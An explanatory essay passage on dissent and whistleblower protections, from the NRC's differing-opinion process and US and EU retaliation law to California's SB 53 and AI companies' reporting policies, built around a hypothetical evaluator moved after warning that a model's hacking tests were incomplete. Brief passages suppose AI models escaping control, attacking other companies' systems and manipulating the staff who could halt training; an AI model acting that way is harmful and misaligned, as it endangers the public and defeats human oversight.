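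In an older case, an employee filed a nine-page opinion on 6 October 2008 about the process for closing GSI-191, a long-running safety question about whether debris from a burst pipe could clog the strainers that protect a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010) lists an email sent the same day to notify the agency's top staff official. According to the NRC index, an outsider later requested all the correspondence, including the director's decision and the appeal, and the agency released records in April 2010.

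Eighteen months after the filing, an outsider could still obtain the opinion and compare it with the agency's response without finding its author. A list of document titles cannot show whether the opinion changed how the NRC closed GSI-191.

Members of Congress have also sought records of staff objections. The NRC is rewriting many of its rules, and one proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that oversee the agency's budget asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the rewrite, along with management's responses. A concern mentioned only to a supervisor would have left no file for them to request.

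The protection has limits. The panel considers the issues as the filer first described them, and a filer who has moved may no longer see new evidence that would strengthen the case. The rules require managers to include filers in further discussions only "as appropriate". An employee worn down by an unwelcome transfer might well withdraw the filing. The agency may then continue to look into the matter, but it no longer has to issue a decision, and the file stays internal.

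A written answer can still be bad, as Thiokol's fax recommending the Challenger launch was. The NRC's panel and appeal make a bad answer less likely, but they mostly help after the agency has adopted a position, and Thiokol's engineers had only one evening to argue against the launch.

### What filers say happened to them

The NRC forbids reprisal against employees who file differing opinions, and it instructs managers not to count a filing against them in performance appraisals. Many employees who filed have still reported harm.

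Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described a 2013 NRC survey of people who had made formal objections. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities. A quarter thought the agency had passed them over for promotion, and a quarter reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues. Only 32 per cent said managers had fully considered their views before deciding.

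These percentages describe a small number of people. When the agency released a study of reprisal in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), it blacked out the results of its surveys of filers because there were so few filers that readers might have identified individuals. The unredacted text shows that some people who had filed differing professional opinions believed the agency had relocated or reassigned them. The agency may therefore have moved some of the people who raised objections, even though it has a duty to answer objections, but the survey recorded what filers believed and did not test the agency's reasons.

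In 2010, the NRC's inspector general examined the complaints about performance reviews. In several cases, the filer's score had dropped in the rating period right after a non-concurrence, but the inspector general could not establish a direct link. Comparing filers with similar employees who had not filed would have helped show whether filing caused the drops, since some employees' ratings fall in any given year.

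Surveys of the whole staff are more encouraging. In 1998, 45 per cent of employees believed it was safe to speak up at the NRC, and by 2015 the figure was 77 per cent. Most of that improvement had come by 2009. Opinions of the formal procedures were worse. In 2015 about a third of employees thought that using them harmed a person's career, and about half did not know. Some 15 per cent said they would be unwilling to use them, and 82 per cent of that group gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. Together these figures suggest that fear would stop about one employee in eight:

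0.15 × 0.82 = 0.12

The study found that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal or a "chilled work environment". In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018), who had followed the issue for years as a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, read the same study as showing that. The disagreement depends partly on definitions. The study defined a chilled work environment as one in which the chilling effect is not isolated and affects, for instance, several people or groups. One employee in eight is not an isolated case, so Lochbaum has the better argument on that definition. Most of the fear may still have come from stories about a few filers, as the study warned could happen.

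### Few filings, slow answers

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. That is too few for a flood of frivolous filings, a natural worry with any procedure that obliges senior people to respond. But each case could take a lot of work. Mike King, the Executive Director for Operations, told the magazine that the agency had been slow to resolve these disagreements and that many were "not all that safety significant".

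Harrison had found the same problem in a review eight years earlier. The review collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures from earlier studies, interviews and written comments. Filers mostly complained that the procedures were ineffective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained that the procedures were inefficient. Harrison called this the project's biggest challenge, because the reviews had to improve while taking fewer staff hours.

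No one seems to have published the share of filings that changed a decision. Harrison could confirm the complaints about delay from the agency's tracking systems, but they held no data for testing the other complaints. Interviewees largely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is generous, but a filer who believes a reactor is unsafe presumably wants more than a hearing, which is all George Ball's colleagues gave his doubts about Vietnam.

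The changes of March 2026 dealt mainly with the managers' complaint.

| Procedure | Before, in business days | New target, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 (historical duration) | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 (target, not always met) | 11 to 21 |

The pressure came partly from outside the agency. The ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, directed the NRC to keep any delay proportionate to the safety significance of the disagreement, and President Trump had ordered a wider reform of the agency. Staff now rank each filing by its importance to safety and check whether the NRC has already dealt with the issue. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish a filing.

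Faster reviews can be as thorough as slower ones. If a panel member used to spend one day in five on a case, the 75 days allowed for the panel's report amounted to 15 days of work, which someone free of other duties could fit into the new schedule. King said the agency had tried the new process on two non-concurrences and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days. Speed also helps the objector, because an answer is of little use after the reactor has restarted.

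But free time does not shorten every step. The 2023 rules let a panel give the filer ten business days to comment on its summary of the issues, which is nearly half of the longest new target. Finding an outside expert can take weeks. Many safety objections are claims that the agency has underestimated a danger, and under the new ranking, an official who shares the agency's view may give such an objection a low rank and a quick review. Two pilots, neither of them a differing professional opinion, are too few to show how often this will happen.

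### NASA, the State Department and the Department of Energy

Other parts of the US government have similar procedures. NASA strengthened its rules on dissent after the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. Managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the shuttle's damaged wing. The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could send criticism of policy directly to senior officials. The Department of Energy has a procedure for differing professional opinions on environmental, safety and health matters, under a 2011 order.

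| Procedure | Does someone have to decide? | Does work stop meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's dissent process | Yes, the next level of management, and if necessary the head of the agency | Preferably, but a project manager may go ahead at risk after informing the level above |
| State Department's Dissent Channel | No, the department's policy planners owe the author a substantive reply | No |
| Department of Energy's differing professional opinions | Yes, a senior manager, after a panel's review | Not automatically, though workers have a separate right to stop in imminent danger |

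NASA's rule is the most useful of the three when time is short. A manager who wants to continue despite an objection has to tell someone more senior. NASA's top launch officials never received such a message in 1986. The Dissent Channel is closer to a reporting procedure, because staff who use it get an answer, but the policy planners who write that answer usually cannot change the policy themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed a dissent channel for a possible government AI project, but designed it as a resolution procedure.

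Nobody knows which design works best, because agencies have hardly measured the results. Harrison drew on a 2013 comparison by a consulting firm that covered NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organisation and the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre. All three judged their procedures only through staff surveys. The drug centre's survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible, which is some evidence for publishing them. Any of these agencies could also count how many filings changed a decision and check where each filer worked two years later.

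## When the law treats a transfer as retaliation

Most employers have no procedure like the NRC's, so an objector whose manager reassigns her usually has to rely on laws against retaliation. The leading American case on reassignment involved a forklift operator and did not concern safety.

Sheila White joined the Burlington Northern railway in Tennessee in June 1997 as a track labourer, the only woman in her department. A manager soon put her on the forklift, which became her main job. In September she complained that her immediate supervisor kept saying women should not work there and had insulted her in front of male colleagues. The railway investigated, suspended the supervisor for ten days and sent him for training on sexual harassment. When the manager told White about this, he also told her that she was being taken off the forklift and would do only ordinary track work, such as replacing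 track parts, cutting brush and clearing litter. He said other workers thought a "more senior man" should have the easier, cleaner job.

The railway had acted on White's complaint and moved her anyway, so an employer can address an objection and still treat the objector badly. In December it also suspended her without pay for insubordination, then decided that she had not been insubordinate and paid her for the 37 days. A jury awarded her $43,500 in total for the reassignment and the suspension.

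The railway appealed, arguing that White had lost no pay through the reassignment, according to *Opening the Floodgates* (2006). Two federal appeals courts had already taken a similar view in other cases, counting only decisions such as hiring, dismissal, promotion and pay. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. White* (2006). It held that an employer's action can be retaliation if it is "materially adverse", meaning that it could well dissuade a reasonable worker from making or supporting a discrimination complaint. White's old and new duties came under the same job description, but the jury could reasonably find the reassignment materially adverse because the track work was dirtier and harder and her colleagues considered the forklift the better job.

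The word "materially" excludes trivial slights. A supervisor who doesn't invite an employee to lunch normally hasn't broken the law, but leaving her out of a weekly training lunch may be unlawful. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Creates New "Reasonable Employee" Standard* repeats this example from the case.

This is in effect a test for the chilling effect, because it depends on how the employer's action would influence someone thinking of complaining. It suits a forced move to worse work. It is less useful to an objector who accepts a better post, because a promotion seldom deters anyone from complaining. The ventilator engineer would have to show that designing the portable model was a worse job, and many engineers would disagree with her. If her manager had instead stopped sending her the test reports, the training-lunch example suggests she might have a claim, though she could bring it only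 if she noticed that the reports had stopped.

### Proving a claim

White sued under Title VII, a law against workplace discrimination. People who report fraud or danger need other statutes, most of which cover one industry or subject. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report securities violations, is a good example of how these statutes work. The employee has to prove three things on the balance of probabilities:

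1. She made a protected disclosure, meaning a report of a kind the statute covers.
2. The employer took an unfavourable personnel action against her.
3. The disclosure was a contributing factor in that action.

The employer can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure.

Sarbanes-Oxley forbids employers to discharge, demote, suspend, threaten or harass an employee, or to discriminate in any other way "in the terms and conditions of employment" (quoted in Sullivan & Cromwell, *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies the Burden of Proof for Sarbanes-Oxley Whistleblower Claims*). The list does not include transfers, so an employee who is moved to a job at the same level must show that her terms and conditions changed. This is harder to show if she lost only her influence than if her duties got worse.

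The third step caused a long dispute in the case of Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed bonds for the bank UBS and had to certify that his published views were his own. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor recommended dismissing him or, if the traders wanted him, making him a desk analyst, who would not have to certify his views. The traders didn't want him, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. The transfer would have kept him employed but removed the certification duty that made his objection awkward.

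A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). A whistleblower has to prove that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action, but not that the employer felt animus, or hostility. Intent still matters in the narrower sense that the employer must have acted at least partly because of the disclosure. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024) notes that about a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes use the same standard.

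The ruling matters for reassignment because managers often move objectors without disliking them. If a contributing-factor statute had covered Allan McDonald's testimony, Morton Thiokol's denial that it meant to punish him would have helped the company little, and its explanation that he had spoken too harshly about NASA could have hurt its defense.

Murray's victory did not end his case. The trial judge had told the jury that a disclosure contributed to the decision if it "tended to affect in any way" that decision, a phrase quoted in Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time because "tended to" set too low a standard. Murray faced the prospect of a new trial thirteen years after his dismissal.

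### An evaluator moved after two weeks

Suppose an evaluator at a large AI company in San Francisco tests whether new models can carry out cyberattacks. On 3 March she emails her director that her team tested the latest model without the software tools customers will have, so the results understate what it can do. She asks him to delay the release. On 17 March he moves her, on the same pay, to a team that measures how politely a customer-service model answers. She can no longer open the cyberattack test results, and the release is still planned for April.

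The hardest part of her claim is showing that the law protects her disclosure. Sarbanes-Oxley would help only if the company's shares trade publicly and the email also concerned a securities violation, such as misleading investors about the tests. Under a statute covering dangers to the public, she would need to show that she reasonably believed the model was dangerous, even if it later turned out to be harmless. Her best evidence is the test records, which she may now need a court order to see.

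She can show that the transfer counts as a personnel action by comparing the two jobs, as White did. A jury could well find that the move harmed her if other evaluators consider grading politeness a step down and the work makes no use of her knowledge of hacking, even if it is less stressful.

To argue that her email was a contributing factor in the transfer, she can show that the director knew about it and moved her 14 days later, though the timing alone would not settle that question. A message in which he called her a distraction would be much stronger evidence.

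The company might then point to a plan it wrote in February to strengthen the customer-service team. If the plan names her, the company has a strong defence. If it only specifies "one evaluator", it explains why the company had to move someone but not why it chose her.

Suppose the jurors think it 60 per cent likely that the company would have moved her anyway. That would satisfy the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that something be more likely than not. Courts don't fix a percentage for clear and convincing evidence, but 60 per cent would probably fall short. When the director had both a business reason and an improper one, the remaining doubt therefore helps the evaluator. This is hard on an honest manager with poor records, but the company controls most of the evidence about its own plans. The higher standard also encourages companies to write down their reasons before moving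 someone.

### Laws that name transfers

Section 2302 of Title 5 of the US Code, which protects federal employees, lists "a detail, transfer, or reassignment" as a personnel action, along with any other significant change in duties, responsibilities or working conditions. If the evaluator worked for a government laboratory, she would not have to argue that a sideways move counts as a personnel action. The statute protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law. She could prove that her warning contributed to the move by showing that the director knew about it and acted soon afterwards.

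In 1978, Congress included transfers among the personnel actions that federal agencies may not take in retaliation for whistleblowing, but employees were still reporting transfers as reprisals in the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is just as explicit. Article 19 requires member states to prohibit retaliation, including "transfer of duties" and "change of location of place of work". Under Article 21, once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds. Murray had to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, but an evaluator in Paris wouldn't have to prove this about her transfer.

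The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report infringements of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. An evaluator who says that her company skipped a necessary test may therefore be protected for reporting a breach, provided she has reasonable grounds to believe it. Her protection would be less certain if she warned about a danger that the Act does not address. The directive also covers contractors and former staff, and protection does not depend on whether safety was part of their job.

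### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its special protection for warnings about catastrophic risk covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a deadly loss of control over a model, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that causes injury or loss.

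Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed whom the law protects. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes. That matters because AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models.

A covered employee may disclose information if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the transparency rules in the same law, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risk, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with certain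 weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify on the death toll alone, and that the definition leaves out cyberattacks directed by people, however large. The San Francisco evaluator found that the model was better at hacking than the tests suggested. Her warning may qualify if she fears that the model will attack companies by itself, but may not if she fears that criminals will use it. An engineer should not have to work that out before emailing her director.

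She may take her warning to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't expressly protect her if she tells the press. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. It must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, its officers and directors must see the reports and responses, except where a report accuses one of them.

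### Losing protection by changing jobs

The evaluator was almost certainly a covered employee when she sent her email on 3 March, and the transfer should not remove the protection for that email. But it could leave her later warnings unprotected. Suppose a former colleague tells her in May that the released model has begun attacking other companies' systems during tests, and she wants to alert the attorney general. Her job is now to measure politeness. On a natural reading of the definition of a covered employee, she is no longer responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, so SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic danger would not cover her.

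LawAI considers the definition unclear and thinks a court may have to interpret it. A broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally. Neither point helps her much if her new duties involve no risk work.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, would still protect her, because it covers any employee who reports a violation of law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company's framework promised to test models with the tools that customers would have, she could safely report that the company had broken that promise. If the framework was vague about tools, she might know of a serious danger but have no violation to report. The transfer could leave her in that position even if her director hadn't intended it.

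The anonymous channel has a similar problem. LawAI thinks that any employee who uses it to report a violation is protected, but doubts that companies must give everyone access. If only a few risk specialists can use it, a manager may easily guess who wrote a report about missing hacking tools. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out who wrote a report.

### Getting the job back

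SB 53 divides the burden of proof the same way as Sarbanes-Oxley. The employee must show that her disclosure contributed to the transfer, and the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate, independent reasons for it. If she wins, the court may also order the developer to pay her legal fees.

The more useful remedy for a reassigned person is a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. A judge can grant one on reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The evaluator could ask to return to the cyber team before the April release, while she could still rerun the test. Walter Tamosaitis, by contrast, obtained his $4.1 million settlement five years after he left the Hanford plant. But an order would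 have to restore the evaluator's access to the results as well as her position, and a judge may hesitate to tell a company who should test its models.

The fine is much weaker. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of SB 53 can cost a developer $1 million. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the fine is at most this share of annual revenue:

$10,000 / $500,000,000 = 0.002%

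A lawsuit by the employee is a better deterrent, if she can afford to wait for the result.

### Congress and New York

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the bill would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to break a law or reach California's threshold of 50 casualties. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

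The bill went to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no further action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the House had passed its version of the defence bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had only got through committee. The protections do not appear to have become law by early December. Any bills still unfinished when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

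Congress could also weaken existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so the effect on California's staff would depend on the wording and on what Congress offered instead.

A New York law for all industries already protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, the law includes contractors and can cover significant harm to a single person. If the evaluator had worked in New York, she could have warned about criminals using the model without estimating how many people might be killed or injured, and the law would still have covered her next warning after a transfer to the politeness team. In September 2026, the state attorney general urged AI workers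 to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

### Who has to answer the objection?

A court hearing a retaliation claim usually doesn't need to decide whether the objector was right. This helps objectors, who can win even if they made an honest mistake. But the evaluator could also win her case and still not know whether the company ever tested the model with the tools, because the company could pay her damages without rerunning any tests.

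The laws differ in what they require for the warning itself.

| Law | Warnings protected | Names transfers? | Response to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employees' statute | Illegality, serious mismanagement, specific dangers to the public | Yes | Agency must investigate and report if the Office of Special Counsel requires it |
| EU directive, with the AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Yes | Follow-up, and feedback normally within three months |
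| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of its transparency rules | No | Monthly updates on reports made through a large developer's internal process |
| New York's general law | Illegality, specific dangers to the public | No | None |

The federal rule comes closest to requiring a resolution. If the Office of Special Counsel finds that a disclosure is probably true, it can make the head of the agency investigate and report in writing, and the whistleblower may comment on the report. The EU rule requires employers to give feedback that includes the grounds for whatever they did, but an employer may satisfy it by explaining why it closed the file.

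SB 53 requires less. The monthly updates it mandates make a report harder to forget, and the evaluator would still get them on her new team. But the company could tell her each month that it was looking into the matter and never decide whether the test was good enough. LawAI notes that if she went to the attorney general instead, that office would have no clear mandate to intervene unless someone had broken a law.

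SB 53 also leaves companies to decide what makes an internal process "reasonable". A company could choose an independent expert to run it, or its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

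## What AI companies promise staff who object

SB 53 leaves large AI developers to design their own channels for staff reports, so an objector's position depends heavily on what her company has promised in writing. Companies usually make these promises in a whistleblowing policy, which explains how to report a problem and forbids retaliation, and a *safety framework*, which sets out how the company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models.

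Of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only OpenAI had published a general whistleblowing policy by early 2026. Anthropic had published a narrower one, for breaches of its safety framework.

### OpenAI's reviews and investigations

OpenAI (2026) distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns in its Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and deliberate violations of the company's safety policies. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally gives an update within 30 days. Investigators gather documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy.

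OpenAI's Compliance team reviews safety concerns, such as a gap in testing or a weak safeguard, with experts on the subject. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. Compliance checks whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. It can then leave the decision with them, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the objector when the review has ended, but the policy doesn't require it to give reasons.

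This policy is closer to a procedure for reporting objections than for resolving them. Suppose the San Francisco evaluator worked under it and reported that the cyberattack tests had left out tools customers would have. Compliance might find that the head of safety knew about the missing tools and approved the tests anyway. Since the right person had known about the problem, the review could end there, and nobody would have to tell the evaluator why the tests were good enough.

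OpenAI has a reasonable case for not letting Compliance overrule specialists, since technical disagreements can be honest and hard for an outsider to judge. But Compliance could ask the specialist who made the decision to explain it in a page, much as the NRC requires its managers to do.

The policy also creates an awkward incentive for the evaluator to allege that a colleague broke the company's framework on purpose. That allegation leads to an investigation and an update within a month, while a report that the tests fell short of the framework leads to a review. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists employee escalation among the ways the company detects safety incidents, and its response teams then look for the root cause. This process helps someone who reports that a model has already done something dangerous more than someone who warns that it might.

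OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes "reducing your responsibilities" and deliberately isolating someone. It does not mention reassignment, but it only lists examples, and an evaluator moved from testing a chatbot for cyberattacks to grading its politeness could argue that the new job carries less responsibility. The definition also covers actions meant to discourage other people from raising concerns. Thirty to 45 days after some misconduct cases, OpenAI may ask the person who complained whether they have faced retaliation. The policy has no such check for safety concerns, although one would be easy to add and would come at a good time to catch a quick transfer.

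In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. But under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, Compliance decides whether an employee's objection reaches the committee.

### Anthropic's reports of noncompliance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, makes firmer promises about a narrower set of objections. The version that took effect in July lets staff report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among recipients that include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

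Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct the problems it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unfounded ones. If an objector changes teams, there would therefore still be a written finding, and the board would know about her report, though the policy does not require Anthropic to show her the finding.

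The main limitation is that an employee has to allege a breach of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it will do by itself from the more ambitious safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An employee who thinks a release is reckless because it falls short of the industry-wide recommendations therefore has no breach to report, even if she is right.

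She could instead comment on a *risk report*, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of its models. The company asks staff to criticise each draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the comments before they approve the report, and the board sees them afterwards. But nobody has to answer the comments, and Anthropic can release a model between reports.

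Staff also need to see the evidence before they can criticise a risk report. Until July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now requires the company to share them with at least 200 employees, while everyone else with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said it made the change because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Restricting sensitive information in this way is ordinary, but a transfer could now remove an objector from the group that sees the unredacted reports.

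Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Sofia Liguori's contract, by contrast, barred her for life from criticising Google DeepMind.

A separate Anthropic policy covers reporting and retaliation. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated version that added reporting channels and an informal way to ask whether something might breach the scaling policy. AIWI analysed the published policy and noted that Anthropic had not made public the documents covering other kinds of misconduct.

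The table compares OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy with Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic also has a separate reporting policy, which may include promises marked "Not stated" in the table.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name reassignment as retaliation? | Not stated, but it lists reduced responsibilities and isolation | Not stated; it promises protection from retaliation without defining it |
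| Must the objector get a written answer? | Not stated; she learns when the review has ended | Not stated; the company must document its findings |
| Who outside her management receives the objection? | Compliance, which may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | Her choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
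| Can the objection delay a release? | Not stated, but a board committee that may receive it can | Not stated, but the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases |
| Does it stay open if she moves? | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does the board or the public hear of it? | A board committee may; publication not stated | The board, every quarter; the public, at the company's discretion, if the report is confirmed and serious |

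Neither company says whether an objection stays open after the person who raised it moves to another role. Promising to keep it open would take very little work, since the people handling the objection already have it in writing.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The table omits Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI because they had not yet published their whistleblowing policies, as AIWI noted after OpenAI revised its policy. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had a private policy covering only its own employees.

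When a company keeps its policy private, job candidates cannot compare it with a competitor's, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken it or quietly weakened it. The policy may still be generous, and staff can presumably read it.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model with dangerous capabilities can go ahead if the company judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The rules for that judgement allow some subjective analysis but do not cover what happens when an evaluator disagrees with the result. The April 2026 version added a section on governance. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called that section thin and noted that the framework still relied on internal judgement.

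### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a percentage for each criterion, with the supporting passages and reasoning. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

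The study treats speak-up culture, roughly how far a company encourages staff to raise concerns, as one part of risk culture, along with the example leaders set and staff awareness of risk. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for risk culture as a whole. Nvidia scored 75 per cent, and Anthropic and xAI each scored 50. For governance, which includes risk culture, Anthropic scored 49 per cent, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12.

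These scores describe what each company wrote in its safety framework, but some companies make their promises to objectors in other documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the Safety Advisory Group oversee the framework and recommend safeguards, and OpenAI scored 90 per cent for having such a committee. Its channels for worried staff are in the Raising Concerns Policy, which already existed in a 2024 version when the study came out. Someone who relied on the framework alone would underestimate what OpenAI promises objectors. A reader could also overestimate what xAI promises, because it scored fairly well on risk culture but keeps its whistleblowing policy private.

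Some of the scores are also out of date. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic has since promised that outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish their concerns, including concerns about its conduct during the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

### Auditors who report to the board

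Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for internal audit. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should adopt an arrangement most listed companies already have. Under this arrangement, the people who build and sell a product are responsible for managing its risks, and risk specialists support them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors do neither job. They check whether the whole system works and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

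Schuett suggests these auditors could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. If the evaluator took her objection to them, they could obtain the test records, check whether the company's procedure called for the missing tools, and ask who approved testing without them. Her transfer would matter much less, because the auditors' access to the records would not depend on her job. The board would also get an account of the problem that had not passed through her director.

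The auditors would judge the company's procedures, though, not whether the model was safe to release. For this to resolve the objection, the board would have to require someone to answer it on its merits.

An audit team may report to the board even though the chief executive can appoint and remove the head of audit. In that case, the auditors have a strong reason to avoid embarrassing the chief executive. Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture an audit team. Giving the board sole power to hire and dismiss the head of audit would make this harder, but not by much if the board usually did what the chief executive wanted.

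The proposal also depends on how well the auditors understand AI evaluations. A good accountant could confirm that the cyberattack test had the right date and signatures without noticing that the missing tools made the result misleading. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but auditors have had far more practice with fraud than with AI evaluations. Audits also slow work down, which managers will see as a drawback, though an objector who wants another week of testing may welcome the delay.

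### Stopping a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent procedure for a scenario in which the US government has taken control of AGI development. The procedure would borrow the NRC's three-person panel and right of appeal, perhaps with members of the project's internal audit team on the panel. A surrogate could present the case to keep the objector anonymous. Both employees and contractors could use the procedure.

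Hastings-Woodhouse goes further than the NRC on emergencies. Any member of the technical staff who feared an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run immediately. The steps would be:

1. The employee tells a designated contact, who carries out the halt. This person has no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. The employee justifies the halt to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams, perhaps within an hour.
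3. If the threat is credible, the board and a senior government official hear about it within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause, unless someone has settled the matter at a lower level.

Toyota has a similar rule for its factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. Such a rule would have been useful to Morton Thiokol's engineers, who objected to the Challenger launch the night before.

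An employee could also use the rule to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker alternative in which staff can only request a pause and the compliance or risk team must respond quickly. That would be safer if saboteurs were the greater danger, but worse if a model could do serious harm while the team was deciding.

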